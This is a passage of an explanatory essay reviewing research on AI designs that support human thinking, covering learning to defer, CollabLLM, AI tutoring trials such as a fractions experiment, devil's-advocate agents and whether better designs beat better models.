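Some designs avoid the problem of bad advice by giving each case to either the person or the machine. In learning to defer, developers train a model both to answer cases and to decide which ones to hand to a person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed a version of this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In a simple form, training reduces the average of

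$$\text{loss} = (1-d)\,e_M + d\,(e_H + c)$$

where d is 1 if the model hands over the case and 0 if it keeps it. The terms $e_M$ and $e_H$ are 1 if the model or the person, respectively, would get the case wrong and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of the person's time. Since the model's mistakes don't count on cases it hands over, it can concentrate on cases where the person is weaker.

Suppose a hospital has 80 routine scans and 20 unusual ones.

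| Who reads the scans | Routine, correct out of 80 | Unusual, correct out of 20 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Doctor alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Model reads routine scans, doctor reads unusual ones | 76 | 16 | 92 |

Synergy is +6 when the doctor and the AI divide the scans. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in their pooled experiments where people and AI divided the work, and Agarwal and colleagues recommended a similar approach for radiology. Dividing the scans prevents automation bias, since the doctor sees no AI suggestion on the ones she reads.

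However, a better model could remove the gain. If a new model reads 17 of the unusual scans correctly, giving them to a doctor who gets 16 right no longer makes sense. A system trained in this way would learn to keep every scan and send none to the doctor.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor stays as accurate when she reads only the scans that the model passes to her. Researchers often test these methods on recorded or simulated human decisions, which cannot show whether this is true. She would also stop reading routine scans, and reading them may be how doctors learn what a normal scan looks like. Learning to defer can therefore improve joint performance without helping the doctor think, and it may weaken her skills.

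### Rewarding the whole conversation

Training a model on people's preferences between single answers does little to encourage it to ask questions, because a finished draft usually looks better than a question. *CollabLLM* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a reply for how much it contributes to the whole conversation. To estimate that contribution, a simulated user continues the conversation after a possible reply.

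For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot for a speech for a colleague's retirement. Writing a draft immediately might earn the chatbot 6 points for that reply, while asking about the colleague first might earn only 3. But the immediate draft needs three rounds of corrections before the speech is good, and a draft written after asking needs only one. If a good speech is worth 8 points and each round of corrections subtracts 1, the whole conversation scores 5 points when the chatbot drafts immediately and 7 when it asks first. Training would therefore favour the immediate draft if it scored only the next reply, but would favour asking first if it scored the whole conversation.

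Compared with baseline models, CollabLLM did 18.5% better on average at tasks such as writing documents, and AI judges rated it 46.3% more interactive. In a study with 201 people, it also raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This is good evidence that developers can make a model a better partner by changing what they train it to do. But satisfaction and speed don't show whether people understood their documents better or could have written a better one alone.

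*Collaborative Gym* (2024) lets researchers compare agents that work with people to agents that work alone. Participants worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, analyse data or summarise research literature. They usually preferred the joint results to those of a fully autonomous agent, but this preference doesn't measure augmentation or synergy. The preference is to be expected when only the user knows what kind of trip she wants, and people may also favour work they helped to shape.

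Some participants first had to take turns with the agent, then used a second version in which either of them could act at any time. After each session, they rated the result and their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They all used the versions in this order, so any preference for the second might have come from practice.

### Teaching people to manage without the tool

Tutoring is a stricter test of whether AI can support thinking, because the aim is for the learner to do better without the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that AI tutors that follow good teaching practice can do better than active classroom lessons. In one such study, a randomised trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a specially designed tutor than in class. Students using the tutor could also work at their own pace,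 so the trial compared self-paced lessons with class lessons as well as AI with a teacher. In the Turkish school trial, by contrast, the hint-giving tutor greatly improved students' performance during practice but left their test scores about the same.

AI can also coach the teacher. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested a system that suggests to human tutors what to say next in online mathematics lessons. In a randomised trial, pupils whose tutors had the system were a few percentage points more likely to master a topic, and pupils with weaker tutors gained the most. The pupils never used the system, so they were learning from better teaching rather than copying a machine's answers. But the trial doesn't show whether the tutors would still teach better without the suggestions.

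Many AI tutors refuse to give complete answers. ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode all emphasise guiding questions. Maier and colleagues note that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that students can get the answers from another chatbot. They therefore tested whether people would learn more if they could still ask for the answer but saw how they were using the AI.

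In their trial, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, an AI assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if asked. After each problem, some participants received short feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. Others could earn 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for guidance or no help, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Another group had both the feedback and the points.

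| Help during practice | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Practice score | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the groups with and without points, the average test score was about 5.5 percentage points higher with feedback, or a third of a question. Maier and colleagues count this as a significant improvement because they had planned in advance to test only for a benefit. The 95% interval for the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% lower to 133% higher, so feedback may have had no effect. Points did not help. People with points used the assistant less, but most of the help they asked for was still the full answer.

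Feedback seems to have worked mainly by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers. Without feedback, people who had asked for one full answer asked for the next one too in about 70% of cases, compared with 56% with feedback. The researchers found no sign that feedback worked better for people who enjoy thinking, which would be an advantage over cognitive forcing if it holds up. Still, people with AI and feedback scored about the same on the test as people who had practised without AI, so the feedback may have protected their learning but didn't improve it beyond what ordinary practice would have achieved.

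### Machines that disagree

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to create more friction. Their paper, *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, is the March preprint that found a fall in research on human agency. They propose that several AI agents work on a question and show the user where they disagree, with one acting as devil's advocate. The user then has to weigh the arguments and decide.

They offer three hypotheses for others to test:

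- In high-stakes decisions, a devil's advocate makes people less likely to surrender their judgement than agents that present a consensus. Brain activity, eye movements and pupil size should show that people are thinking harder.
- Friction helps only up to a point. If it exceeds what someone can hold in working memory, she gives up and accepts an answer anyway.
- Seeing a disagreement reduces people's false sense of understanding more than a single explanation does, and novices rely on it more than experts when they revise their beliefs.

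Xu and colleagues have tested none of these. They suggest analysing people's choices with a model in which someone gathers evidence until she reaches a threshold for accepting or rejecting a suggestion. Her starting point, z, lies between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). If the evidence favours neither choice, she accepts with probability z. Someone who starts at 0.9 out of habit would then accept 90% of suggestions, whether good or bad.

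Friction is supposed to move the user's starting point back to 0.5. If it did only that, she would reject half of the good suggestions along with half of the bad ones. Friction improves her decisions only if it also helps her learn more from the evidence. A convincing argument from a devil's advocate might help her do that, or it might lead her to abandon a correct answer.

The second hypothesis could be hard to refute, because someone could blame any failure on too much friction. Researchers would need to measure each person's limit beforehand. The third hypothesis fits poorly with the paper's own warning that novices may fall back on automation bias when they face detailed disagreement. Xu and colleagues want friction to adjust to the user for this reason. They would also ban it in simple searches and in emergencies, where a delay could be fatal.

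### Tools for thought

A larger group of researchers is working on less confrontational designs. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* is a team of social scientists, engineers and designers that wants AI developers to focus "not just on automation, but on augmentation". Its nine lines of work include critical thinking, learning, meetings and splitting data analysis into steps that people can check. It plans to produce design principles and working systems. So a company that invests heavily in automation can also fund research on human thinking, but we can infer little from this about how much the team influences Microsoft's products.

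Several members helped organise a workshop with the same name at the CHI conference in Yokohama in April 2025. Fifty-six people took part, and the organisers accepted 34 of more than 70 submissions. In their account of the workshop, Tankelevitch and colleagues describe how AI might improve thinking by challenging people with questions, structuring tasks such as generating ideas, or presenting the same information in another form. Many of these designs help people reason forward to their own solution. The usual alternative is to give them a finished answer and ask them to work backwards to check it.

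Timing may matter as much as the kind of help. If an AI system offers ideas too early, people can fixate on them, but the same ideas might be useful once people have some of their own. The workshop also included work on agents that ask engineers reflective questions as they design, which appeared to help them clarify their aims and explore the problem. Most of the contributions were designs, theories and early studies, so the workshop is better evidence of interest in the subject than of results. The organisers list the effects of prolonged use as an open question.

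### A better design or a better model?

Most experiments on these designs are short. Participants spent about 15 minutes on Buçinca's task and about an hour on Ghosh's. After six months, people may click through a question that made them stop and think on the first day, as happens with repeated medical alerts. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals to rotate overseers and enforce breaks would need longer trials for the same reason.

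None of these experiments compares the gain from a design with the gain from a better model for the same people and tasks. Chang and colleagues came close when they gave people either GPT-4o or a much weaker model. GPT-4o's advantage was 4 points smaller when people had to try each question before consulting the model, so trying first had a less favourable effect on scores with GPT-4o than with the weaker model. This fits the worry that forcing people to think first works best with weak models. But in Wu and colleagues' tests with simulated users, the weakest model gained nothing from collaboration and a stronger one gained a great deal on research tasks, so better models may also make some designs more useful.

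An experiment could measure both effects by giving people either an old or a new model, with or without a design that supports thinking. The results might look like this:

| Joint score out of 100 | Ordinary design | Design that supports thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 76 |
| New model | 75 | 77 |

The design adds 6 points to the old model but only 2 to the new one. A researcher who tested it only with the old model would conclude that it helps more than the upgrade, which adds 5 points. A company that was going to upgrade anyway should expect only 2 points from the design. Even so, a design that cost a few thousand dollars might be a better investment than a model that cost hundreds of millions, depending on how many people used each and for how many tasks.

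The answer could differ greatly between kinds of work. In Merali's experiment, consultants' analysis and writing were no better with the strongest models than with weaker ones, so for such tasks even a small gain from a better design might be worth more than a stronger model. The translators he studied did improve with stronger models, so their employers might reasonably wait for the next model.

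Critics of the field can also argue that the present designs are weak because so few people have worked on them. This may be true, since the first language models were also a poor guide to the potential of the technology. But if disappointing results can be explained this way, they can't count against investing more in such designs, while good results would still count in favour. To make the argument testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how large a gain they expect from a larger research effort, and by when.

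They would also have to decide which score should improve. In the fractions trial, adding feedback to the AI raised the practice score only from 77% to 79%, but it raised the score on the test without AI from 62% to 67%. A comparison that measured only how people perform with the AI would have missed most of this improvement.
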